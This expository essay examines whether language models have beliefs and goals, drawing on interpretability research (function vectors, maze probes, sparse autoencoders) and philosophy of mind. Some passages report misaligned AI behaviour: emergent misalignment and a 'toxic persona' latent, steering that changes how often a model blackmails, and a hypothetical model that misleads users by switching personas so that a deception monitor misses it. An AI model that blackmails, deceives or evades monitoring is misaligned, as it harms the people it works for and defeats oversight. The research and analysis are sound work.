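- Planning: it plays a central part in building larger plans.

Williams applied these criteria to two kinds of representation. The first is the function vector, which *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024) described. Suppose a prompt gives the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then the word "big", and the model answers "small". A few attention heads carry a compact representation of the task (here, giving the opposite). Researchers average each of these heads' outputs over many such prompts and add up the averages to get the function vector. If they add this vector to the model's activations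 on a prompt without examples, the model still performs the task.

The second kind is the output feature, which comes from circuit tracing. Researchers replace parts of the model with simpler components that imitate those parts using far fewer active units, then trace how these units affect one another. Output features are the units that directly change the probability of particular next tokens. Like SAE latents, they belong to an approximation of the model.

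Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in 2025 to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. They found that the model selects a possible last word for the second line before it writes the words that lead up to it. A writer who chose each word only on reaching it could easily end the line without a rhyme. Friedman and Duede illustrate this with a line that could end in either "hat" or "cat". If the model selects "hat", the feature for "hat" concerns a word still several words away and helps shape the words in between. But "cat" also continues to influence the line, and the model often writes words that would suit either ending.

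Williams concludes that both kinds of representation can be abstract, plausibly have a directive function, and can concern tokens at least ten positions ahead. Commitment and planning are harder to establish, partly because of the influence of rejected options such as "cat". In the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, Williams calls the overall result "mixed": the representations are like intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways. In a more favourable paper, Williams, Nina Rajcic and others argue that all three kinds of intention philosophers have required of artists may arise in some generative models.

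Friedman and Duede object to the argument about commitment because people often carry out one plan in a way that leaves a fallback open. A model that writes a line suitable for "cat" may likewise still be committed to "hat". Their objection shows that the model could be committed despite the influence of "cat", but not that it is. A person with a fallback still needs a reason to switch to it. Researchers could look for similar resistance in the model by strengthening the "cat" feature at different points in the line. If the model settles on "hat" at some point, changing the ending should require strengthening "cat" more after that point than before it, even where the words written so far suit both endings.

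Function vectors also vary with question format, so the vector that drives a task in one format is not a general representation of the concept behind it. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opielka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors from different formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found that vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles to each other. If a function vector were an intention to give a word's opposite, the model would need a different intention for each format. They also found other vectors that represent the concept more consistently across formats.

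### Finding the goal in a maze

Researchers have even less evidence about goals and desires. Friedman and Duede reported in May 2026 that few studies had looked for desires in models the way others had looked for beliefs.

On a common philosophical account, desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply this account to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue tasks over longer periods. One agent in a simulated town started with a description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. The goal was a sentence stored outside the language model, and the program supplied it to the model when it was time to plan. The agent could therefore pursue the same goal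 for days without any lasting representation of it in the model's activations.

Goldstein and Levinstein look for desires and intentions in a model's internal representations and in its dispositions to act. The best direct evidence on goals comes from an experiment that examined both. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move through a maze to a goal square, one step at a time. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide, and the model saw the whole maze as text.

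Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, so it was not relying on habits such as always heading right. It also solved every maze in which it had to fetch a key to open a door. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs. In these mazes, 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

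The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations. In mazes 11 squares wide, a simple linear probe identified only 39 percent of the squares correctly, while a small neural network identified 76 percent. The network typically placed the goal less than two squares from its true position, even in the largest mazes. The reconstructed maps explained some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one, as if the model were pursuing its goal with a mistaken map. But some of these matches must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right. Overall, the real maze predicted about 87 percent of the model's moves, compared with 82.5 percent for the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the reconstructed map did worse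 because their method forced a blurred representation of the goal into a single square.

Researchers used another set of probes to try to read the model's next ten moves from its activations. The best probe identified the next move 66 percent of the time after the model had reasoned about the maze and 42 percent of the time before, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The best probe got the first five moves all correct in 7 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because someone who knew only the rough direction of the goal could also do much better.

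It is also unclear whether the model uses what the probes detected. The researchers copied activations from versions of the maze in which they had moved the goal or the agent. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked did not change the model's choice of move. Changing every layer at once did have an effect, either at the tokens that described the maze or at the token just before the move. Arghal and colleagues say that causal links have not yet been established.

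Even a perfect map with a proven causal role would show that the model represents the goal square's position, not that it has the goal of getting there. A model told to avoid that square would need to represent its position just as accurately. To isolate the goal, researchers could keep the maze the same and change only the instruction from "reach the square" to "avoid the square". Any representation that changed with the instruction and reversed the model's moves would be a better candidate for a desire than a map is.

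### The toxic persona

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the useless key might have attracted the model because keys are associated with progress in games. Language models learn such associations from text, much of which is by and about people. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that models infer and represent the beliefs and goals of a text's likely author, and that these representations influence how they continue the text.

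*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of chatbots. In one example, a story has Linda ask David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model must represent what each of them knows and wants. According to the theory, training on large amounts of text gives a model a repertoire of characters, or personas, and the later training that turns it into a chatbot mainly refines one of them, the Assistant. The theory therefore predicts that models contain human psychological concepts and use the same ones for the Assistant as for people in stories. The emotion vectors are a good example.

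Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. As Marks and colleagues recount, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in GPT-4o in 2025 and found SAE latents that became more active in the misaligned models. Steering with one of them, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, could increase or suppress the bad behaviour more strongly than steering with the others. This latent also fires on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have made the Assistant more like a kind of character the model could already represent.

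On this theory, training data are evidence about what kind of person the Assistant is. A model might start with a 1 percent probability that the Assistant is malicious. If a malicious programmer would plant a security flaw half the time and an honest one only 1 percent of the time, one example of a planted flaw raises that probability to about 34 percent. If the user asked for the flaw and both programmers would be equally likely to supply it, the probability stays at 1 percent. Experimental results are consistent with this reasoning. Models trained to write insecure code become broadly misaligned, but not when the prompts in the same training data ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues find the comparison with updating probabilities useful but think a strict version of it claims too much.

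The latents found for personas may not match everyday character traits one to one. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found a direction for "evil" and broke it down into latents for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. "Evil" would then be another broad concept that a dictionary divides into narrower ones, as may happen with "deception".

Marks and colleagues point out that the evidence may be biased towards their theory. If representations learned from human text are easier to interpret than those a model develops later, researchers will mostly find the ones the theory predicts. The theory can also be hard to refute. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and changed its answer. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character but failed,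 like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if humanlike behaviour supports the theory and other behaviour counts as a failed portrayal, few observations could count against it.

### Whose goals are they?

If the toxic persona latent is active while a chatbot gives harmful advice, it may represent a character's aims rather than the model's, just as a novelist can plan a murder in detail on behalf of a villain without wanting anyone dead. Marks and colleagues consider it sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as to any character in a story, but risky to attribute them to the language model that produces it. On fictionalist views, attributions to the Assistant are true only within the story.

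The distinction matters less for predicting behaviour than it would with a novelist, because an Assistant with access to email can send a threat to a real person, whereas a villain in a novel can't. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore reject the idea that emotion representations are unimportant because they are "just" part of simulating a character.

The distinction would matter a great deal if the model had goals that the Assistant lacked. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals of its own. At the other, it has goals that may be quite alien and plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves those goals. Between these extremes, a simple mechanism might select which character the model plays, and its selections could serve a purpose that no character has.

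They illustrate this last possibility with a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Suppose developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know. The system misleads the user in both cases, but a monitor that looked for a character's intention to deceive could detect only the first.

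Sturgeon and colleagues found some separation between a character's beliefs and the model's, since ordinary role-play changed the model's statements far more than what it represented as true. A comparable test for goals would give a character a goal and check whether that goal still influenced the model after the role-play ended.

When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without marking it as a user's message, the model continued it as if it were part of a computer file, which suggests that the model is not always pursuing the Assistant's aims. But they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip, in which heads would lead to a probability problem and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. In 50 versions of this test, it generally favoured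 the outcome that led to the task the Assistant preferred, while the model before chatbot training typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The model might have acquired preferences of its own that mirror the Assistant's, or the Assistant's preferences might have carried over to the other characters it plays, including the user, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

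## Is the mismatch a fault of the dictionary or a fact about the model?

When a latent fits a word badly, the dictionary may be at fault, the latent may be mislabeled, or the model may not have the concept. Reading more labels can't show which of these is the cause. Researchers have made progress by changing one thing at a time. They have planted known features in artificial data, searched the same activations with probes, trained dictionaries of other designs, and replaced the model with an untrained network.

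### Planting the features

Researchers choose the features in artificial data, so any feature missing from the dictionary is a fault of the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained SAEs of four designs with exactly 3,200 latents and about 20 active, matching the data in a way that nobody can for a real model.

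When all the features were equally common, TopK dictionaries recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 percent of the variation but recovered almost none of the features. In one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs failed because of how they learn. In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about one example in 16 to about one in 300,000. TopK then recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common features. If real dictionaries behave the same way, they are much more likely to miss a rare concept, such as a particular kind of deceit, than a common one.

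A September 2026 study had even worse results with the simplest kind of SAE, which relies on a sparsity penalty. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, set out to map when a dictionary recovers planted features and when it merges them. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most about eight active at a time. Some features were paired as parent and child, and the child never occurred without its parent. For a single pair, theory predicts that the dictionary with the lowest loss has one latent for the parent and another for parent and child together.

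None of the 200 dictionaries recovered all the features, and none merged a pair. Recovery required every feature to have its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95, and even in the best setting only 3.6 percent of features had one. The dictionaries still rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but they used far too many latents. In the setting without pairs, an average example contained eight features but activated about 123 of the 256 latents. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. The result barely changed when Plascencia trained one group of dictionaries for twice as long, or used a faster, more common training method on 3,300 more.

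These dictionaries are unlike published ones. Almost half of their latents were active at once, compared with fewer than 300 out of a million or more in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, and a TopK dictionary could not behave this way. The study is therefore more useful as evidence that good reconstruction can hide a complete failure than as an estimate of how much published dictionaries miss. SAEs also do better on easier data. The one that Chanin and colleagues trained on four independent features whose directions did not overlap recovered all four.

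Dictionaries often miss features that researchers have planted in a model, so the lack of a latent for "intends" is mainly evidence against the method. If dictionaries recovered planted features reliably, it would be good evidence that the model does not represent intending. Tests with planted features can't settle the question alone, though, because researchers plant sparse directions that add up, and a language model may represent some things differently.

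### Comparing dictionaries with probes

The dictionary is at fault if it has no latent for a property that probes can detect in the model. If a range of probes can't detect the property either, the word for it may not match anything the model represents.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made the comparison on 113 tasks mentioned earlier, mostly with Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on 16 or 128 of them. They then tried several methods on each task and kept the one that did best on a validation set. Including the SAE classifiers among these methods slightly reduced average performance on new examples. Including them also didn't help when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. Classifiers with 128 latents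 did better than those with 16, as one would expect if many of the properties were spread over several latents.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had the label "mentions of living rooms" and an AUC of 0.99 on English text. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On French translations, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Ordinary probes were generally more robust to such changes, which suggests that the activations contained information the chosen latents lacked. The latent may detect the English phrase very well, but its label also covers mentions of living rooms in other languages.

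Sometimes only the label is wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the labels for Italy would have missed this latent and might have blamed the dictionary or doubted that the model had the concept.

Probes learn from people's labels and can learn their mistakes, a weakness that latents don't share. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fires on ungrammatical sentences and compared it with a standard dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. Where the two differed, the labels often looked wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from 25 percent of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On those sentences, the single latent matched the vote considerably more often than an ordinary probe trained on the labels did. People disagree more about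 intentions than about grammar, so a latent that departs from their labels for "intends" could turn out to separate the cases better than the labels do.

### Changing the design

Researchers can also keep the same language model and change the design of the dictionary. If a mismatch disappears, the old design probably caused it. A mismatch that persisted under every reasonable design would be better evidence that the model's categories differ from those of folk psychology.

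The best-known redesign is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 latents are trained to reconstruct each activation on their own, as are the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss adds up the errors of these four smaller dictionaries and the full one.

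The word "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose again that its activation is p + c, where p stands for "starts with S", c stands for "short", and the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The latent for S is in the smallest dictionary, and the latent for "short" is only in the larger ones. The smallest dictionary's squared error is 1 if the S latent fires, because it returns p, and 2 if the S latent doesn't fire, because it returns nothing. In an ordinary dictionary, the latent for "short" could supply the missing p without reducing accuracy, but the smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka dictionary can't use that latent, so training favors keeping the S latent active.

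Matryoshka dictionaries greatly reduced absorption. In Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 latents active per token, the absorption rate for first letters was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar dictionary. The Matryoshka dictionary needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three. However, its reconstruction explained 70 percent of the variation instead of 72, and it took about 50 percent longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, a latent for female words stopped firing on the name "Lily" when the researchers enlarged an ordinary dictionary from 300 latents to 1,000. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its general latent for female words still fired on both names. The model stayed the same within each comparison, so most of the absorption in these tests came from the way researchers had trained the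 dictionaries.

A low absorption rate does not guarantee an accurate dictionary. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers measure absorption against probe directions, not the model's own units. The model itself might handle some special cases separately from the general one. A dictionary that reproduced this separation would describe the model correctly but score badly for absorption. A Matryoshka dictionary, which favours general latents by design, could hide the separation.

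The redesign also leaves other faults uncorrected. A Matryoshka dictionary was among the three designs that recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the planted features of unequal frequency. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the design does not guarantee that different training runs will produce the same useful latents. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released in 2023 and 2024, including this one, as a basis for classifiers. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

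### Building the hierarchy in

A dictionary can contain a general latent and a specific one without the second being a kind of the first. Researchers usually pair a general "parent" latent with a specific "child" by checking that the child fires only when the parent does. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check can go wrong. One latent fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but it also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those two words counted as one of its children. Cao and colleagues therefore added a second condition. They train a probe for the child's concept and require both latents' directions to be among the five in the dictionary that best match the probe.

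The Tree SAE assigns each child latent to a parent and lets it fire only when the parent fires. During training, it moves children that never fire to parents with more work to divide among their children. In GPT-2 Small, the Tree SAE had about as little absorption and splitting as a Matryoshka SAE, rebuilt activations better, and contained many more pairs that met both conditions. It also had many latents that never fired, and some of its pairs still failed the second condition. The firing rule isn't evidence about the model, because it is built into the design. The match between directions is more informative, since the design encourages it but does not enforce it.

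Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (June 2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six dictionary designs on image models. An ordinary TopK dictionary already contained sensible hierarchies. Matryoshka designs reduced the familiar kind of absorption, in which the parent latent does not fire at all. They remained prone to a softer kind, in which both latents fire but the parent tends to be weaker when the child is stronger. If the same happens in language models, a safety monitor that triggers when a "deception" latent passes a set level could miss clear cases. Most hierarchies had only two levels, and one design with a built-in hierarchy produced children that were more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

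The results were similar for three image models trained in different ways. Grandien and colleagues take this as a strong indication that the difficulty comes from how researchers train SAEs and not from the models. But one of their examples suggests the opposite. In a dictionary for CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, a single general latent covered both swimming pools and billiards tables. The two look nothing alike, but the word "pool" is used for both in English captions, so this odd category may accurately reflect what CLIP learned. If so, a dictionary for DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone, should not contain it. A comparison like this could also show whether an odd boundary around "belief" comes from the training text.

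### Networks that have learned nothing

A dictionary can yield well-labelled latents even when the model has learned nothing for it to discover. Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same average size and spread. Labels still scored well, and the scores came closest to those of trained models for the larger networks. When the researchers instead fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, scores fell to nearly chance. The labels for random networks therefore described something real, probably a pattern in the text. A word such as "serendipitous" occurs rarely and always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random layers may largely preserve that pattern.

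Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. A typical latent in a random network fired on one token or a handful, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. They stress that they do not claim SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

An untrained network could have a latent that fires on the word "believes", and "belief" could score well as its label. Such a latent would not be evidence for or against folk-psychological vocabulary, because a trained model could represent belief elsewhere. It would be more damaging to the vocabulary if a trained model's later layers had abstract latents for many subjects, but every latent with a mental label still fired only on a few words.

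Korznikov and colleagues made the opposite comparison, using a trained model and partly random dictionaries. In one version, each decoder direction started out random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Its labels scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. It was as good as they were at editing facts, such as changing the country a model places Paris in without changing the language it assigns to Parisians. One of the partly random dictionaries had a latent for "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

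This version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along some learned direction. That leaves plenty of room to learn, since two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the study's main model, typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the decoder directions were fixed completely, one design explained 58 percent of the variation instead of 85, and scores for editing facts also fell. Even then, the best single latent for a concept such as sentiment was sometimes as accurate as the best one in a trained dictionary. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will fit almost any label by luck.

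### From letters to mental states

Most measurements of splitting and absorption use categories such as first letters, places, species and colours, because researchers can list the right answers for them. There is less evidence on psychological words, and it is of a different kind.

In one example, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026) used a dictionary to decompose a direction associated with declining to answer. Its latents concerned hedging, polite and official-sounding language, the first person, apology, and the opening word "As". Only the "As" latent had passed a causal test, and it produced the opening word through which the direction had its effect. The dictionary explained half of the variation, and the paper warns that splitting and absorption may have affected the list of latents.

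Refusal in this model may be largely a style of speech, in which case "the model decided not to answer" misdescribes it. Or the model may represent a decision, and the dictionary may have captured only its verbal consequences. A Matryoshka dictionary for the same activations might help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could also prevent the model from starting with "As" and see whether the direction still makes it refuse. The dictionary had no latent for confabulation, or making up an answer, but because half of the variation is unexplained, this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

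*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) describes a way to separate uncertainty from incorrectness, which often occur together. Because a model can be unsure and right, or confident and wrong, the method sorts answers to multiple-choice questions into four groups and looks for latents that are more active when the model is uncertain but not when it is incorrect. The paper cautions that even these latents may respond to something else, such as the difficulty of the question. A significant difference in average activity is also a much weaker result than good recall. A latent that fires on 20 percent of uncertain answers and 5 percent of confident ones can easily pass the test while missing four fifths of the uncertain answers.

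One of the tasks Kantamneni and colleagues used was recognising happiness in tweets. But their classifiers combined many latents, and the average results don't show how often a latent labelled "happiness" fails to fire on a happy tweet. The breakdown of the "evil" direction into narrower latents is also suggestive, but it is a single decomposition and doesn't compare dictionaries of different sizes.

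Applying these studies to the concepts of belief and goal is therefore an extrapolation. Dictionaries may capture belief less well than spelling, because particular attitudes are rare and the planted features that dictionaries missed were mostly rare. But they may also capture it better, because first letters are an unusual test for a dictionary, and stable latents have broad meanings more often than latents for word fragments do.

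Researchers could test this directly by writing thousands of stories about who believes what, since they would then know where a "belief" latent ought to fire. They could vary the verb and the subject matter, and measure the latent's recall in ordinary and Matryoshka dictionaries of several sizes, with a random network for comparison. If a probe trained on beliefs about cups also worked for beliefs about elections, while the latent missed many of them in the ordinary dictionaries but few in the Matryoshka ones, the fault would lie with the ordinary dictionaries. If every dictionary design produced separate latents for cups and elections, and no probe trained on one worked for the other, the more likely explanation would be that the model has no general representation of belief.

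## Does it follow that models have no beliefs or goals?

The poor fit between latents and mental words can be turned into an argument that language models have no beliefs or goals at all:

1. A system has beliefs and goals only if it has discrete inner states that have the right contents and cause its behaviour.
2. The features that the best methods find are the model's real inner units.
3. Those features do not match the concepts of belief and goal.
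4. Therefore the model has no beliefs or goals.

Philosophers who take a light-duty view of folk psychology reject the first step. But even if we accept that step, the argument may fail because the second and third steps also have problems.

### Sixteen propositions in one network

The argument adapts one that Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made about people in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Connectionist models, the ancestors of today's language models, explain thinking in terms of networks of simple linked units. Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if a certain kind of connectionist model is right about human memory, then people have no beliefs. They took no position on whether such models are right. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can use the same claim to conclude that the models are wrong.

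The argument depends on the claim that folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are states that have meanings, cause behaviour and other beliefs, and are functionally discrete. Beliefs are functionally discrete if a person can gain, lose or use them one at a time. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send e-mail and to talk to her assistant. We assume that there is a fact about which reason made her go, even if either would have been enough.

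Older computer models of memory work this way. They give each proposition its own node in a diagram, so a programmer can delete one without changing the rest. For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). The network learned all 16 and also answered correctly that cats have legs and do not have scales, neither of which was in its training data.

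No part of this network stands for "dogs have fur". Each of its 68 connections helps to store many propositions, so Ramsey and colleagues thought it made no sense to ask whether one stored proposition had produced a particular answer. They then trained a second network on the same 16 propositions plus "fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, and they could not single out any of the differences as the new belief. The two networks also had nothing in common in their units or connections that would explain why both "believe" that dogs have fur. Folk psychology treats everyone who believes this as alike in one respect, but the networks that store it seemed to have no such shared feature.

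### Churchland's case against the whole theory

The philosopher Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, had already argued for eliminativism without relying on any particular network. In his view, folk psychology is a theory with laws, such as that people are pleased when they discover that something they hoped for is true. He thought this theory was probably false. He argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, or how an infant learns before it has language, and that it has hardly improved since Sophocles. People once applied it to the wind and the sea, but now apply it only to people and other animals. He also argued that it has no clear connection to physics, biology or neuroscience.

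Churchland imagined a future science that describes a brain's state as a solid shape in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence would be a one-dimensional projection of that shape, like a shadow, carrying some information about the state but missing most of it. Language models resemble this picture, since an activation has thousands of dimensions and the model writes one token at a time. But a shadow can show an outline accurately, so the richness of the inner state is not enough to make belief talk false. The state would also have to behave quite differently from the way folk psychology describes.

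Churchland complained that folk psychology was unproductive and did not connect with the underlying mechanism, but both complaints are weaker for models than they were for people. Researchers started from the words "desperate" and "believes" and found directions that change how often a model blackmails someone or which colour it gives for a cup. Churchland could reply that folk psychology only seems to succeed here because people apply it selectively and force their interpretations, as he suspected they did when explaining other people. Applying mental words to chatbots might then be a return to attributing fury to the sea, as people once did.

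He also warned against saving a theory by defining its states only by what they do. An alchemist could have defended the "spirit of mercury" this way, by defining it as whatever state makes a substance shine and melt.

### Can directions make a network discrete?

Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that a network might store propositions discretely in a way nobody had noticed. A word processor, for example, may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory and still delete that sentence alone. They admitted that finding a hidden code like this would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to show that one was likely.

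Directions in activation space are the best candidate so far. Suppose two neurons store two properties, the first along (0.6, 0.8) and the second along (0.8, −0.6). If a token has the first property to degree 2 and the second to degree 1, the activation is

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1)

Both neurons help store both properties, but a later layer can measure the activation along each direction separately, which gives 2 and 1. If a researcher removes the first property, the activation becomes (0.8, −0.6) and the measurements become 0 and 1. The second property is unaffected, though in a real model interference would disturb it slightly.

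In their 1990 argument, Ramsey and colleagues assumed that when the units and connections that store one item are active, everything else stored in them is active too. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, offered a counterexample, and the two neurons above are another. Researchers can also answer, for language models, the kind of question that Ramsey and colleagues thought senseless. For example, Chanin and colleagues traced the model's answer about the first letter of "short" mainly to a single latent. The models also have an orderly structure, since Steele and colleagues found the same arrangement of value slot and routers in three families of models.

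This discreteness is in the model's activations while it processes a text. Ramsey and colleagues had already rejected the idea that a belief is a pattern of activation, because the pattern disappears when the input does. A belief can persist when you aren't thinking about it, as your belief that kangaroos are marsupials probably has for years. They also rejected the idea that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce such a pattern, because the dispositions in their network could not be separated from one another.

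Chalmers (*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) places lasting beliefs in a network's weights and active judgements in its activations. The evidence about weights is mixed. Chalmers recounts that Meng and colleagues found a middle layer that was crucial when the model GPT-J completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers can adjust that layer to make a model answer "Rome" and advise people who want to see the tower to fly there. This looks like changing one belief, much as Henry lost one. But the edited model does not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when given "Rome has a tower called", and such methods handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. The edit may have changed an association between words more than a belief about the tower.

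Discreteness is easier to find in language agents. In the agent that planned a Valentine's Day party, someone could delete the stored sentence that gave its goal without changing the other stored sentences, as propositional modularity requires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that such agents have beliefs and desires, even in the sense of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that these attitudes are relations to inner, sentence-like representations. If they are right, an agent could pass the strict test in the first step even if the model inside it failed.

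### Real units at the wrong level

The second step treats a list of latents as a list of the model's parts. Existing dictionaries do not justify this, because the latents change with the dictionary's size, its sparsity and the random seed. Even a perfect dictionary might describe the model at the wrong level.

Ramsey and colleagues limited their argument to networks that compete with belief as psychological explanations. A network that only implements a psychological process, as electronic circuits implement a program, would not threaten beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* (revised 2024) describes a similar defence of beliefs in people by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued that the brain's wiring is the wrong place to look for them, just as a computer's circuitry is the wrong place to look for the symbols in its programs. A model's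 features might be related to its beliefs as letters are to sentences. The second step therefore needs a reason to think that beliefs would have to appear among the features and not in the way the features combine.

### A list of words is not a list of beliefs

The third step is largely true, but it is much weaker evidence than it seems. Chalmers distinguishes finding the concepts a system uses from finding its attitudes to propositions. Sparse autoencoders are better suited to the first task, since many of their latents seem to stand for single concepts. A belief requires several concepts arranged into a proposition, and an attitude towards that proposition.

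Suppose a perfect dictionary shows that the latents for "Anna", "Ben" and "trusts" are active. The model might be representing that Anna trusts Ben or that Ben trusts Anna, and it might believe this, have it as a goal, or suppose it for the sake of argument. The same latents would be active in all six cases. Chalmers points out that such differences can matter a lot, because a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

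A larger dictionary could not solve this by having a latent for every proposition. With 10,000 names, there are almost 100 million propositions of the form "X trusts Y" about two different people. That is about three times the number of latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and it covers only one verb. Chalmers allows that some latents may stand for whole propositions, such as "this code is unsafe", or for attitudes, such as uncertainty. But he thinks there cannot be a latent for every proposition.

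We should expect to find a list of features that resemble concepts whether or not the model has beliefs, so the list can't settle the question, just as separate dictionary entries for "Anna" and "trust" don't show what any English speaker believes. To support the conclusion, the third step would have to be that no combination of features plays the role of a belief or goal, which nobody has shown. For beliefs that a model attributes to characters in a story, the value slot and the belief router suggest that such a combination does exist, with one part for the content and another that selects whose view to report.

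### What would have to be added

Chalmers would first add a way to tell which concepts belong together. He discusses a method by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt that uses one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to detect which name goes with which country. If a text places Greg in Italy and someone else in France, the method can recover "Greg lives in Italy" as a unit. It relies on the model using shared values in a small part of activation space to mark concepts that belong together. Researchers still have to choose in advance which kinds of fact to look for.

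Researchers would also have to identify the attitude. Existing methods are mostly designed to detect something like belief. Researchers can train a probe for truth on statements they know to be true or false, but they have no comparable list of what a model wants.

A third requirement is a theory of what gives an inner state its meaning. Chalmers calls this psychosemantics, and says that most such theories rely on information, use or both. A unit represents cats on an information-based theory if it responds to cats, and on a use-based theory if it leads the system to talk about cats or look for them. Researchers rely on information when they label a latent by the texts that activate it, and on use when they steer with it. Use matters most for goals. But the same action can serve different goals depending on what the system believes, so researchers can't infer a system's goals from its behaviour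 without also working out some of its beliefs.

With all this in place, researchers could attempt what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so the list would never end. A useful log would keep only the active or most important attitudes. It could also record which attitudes led to which others, so that researchers could answer the kind of question people ask about Alice when they use folk psychology. Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

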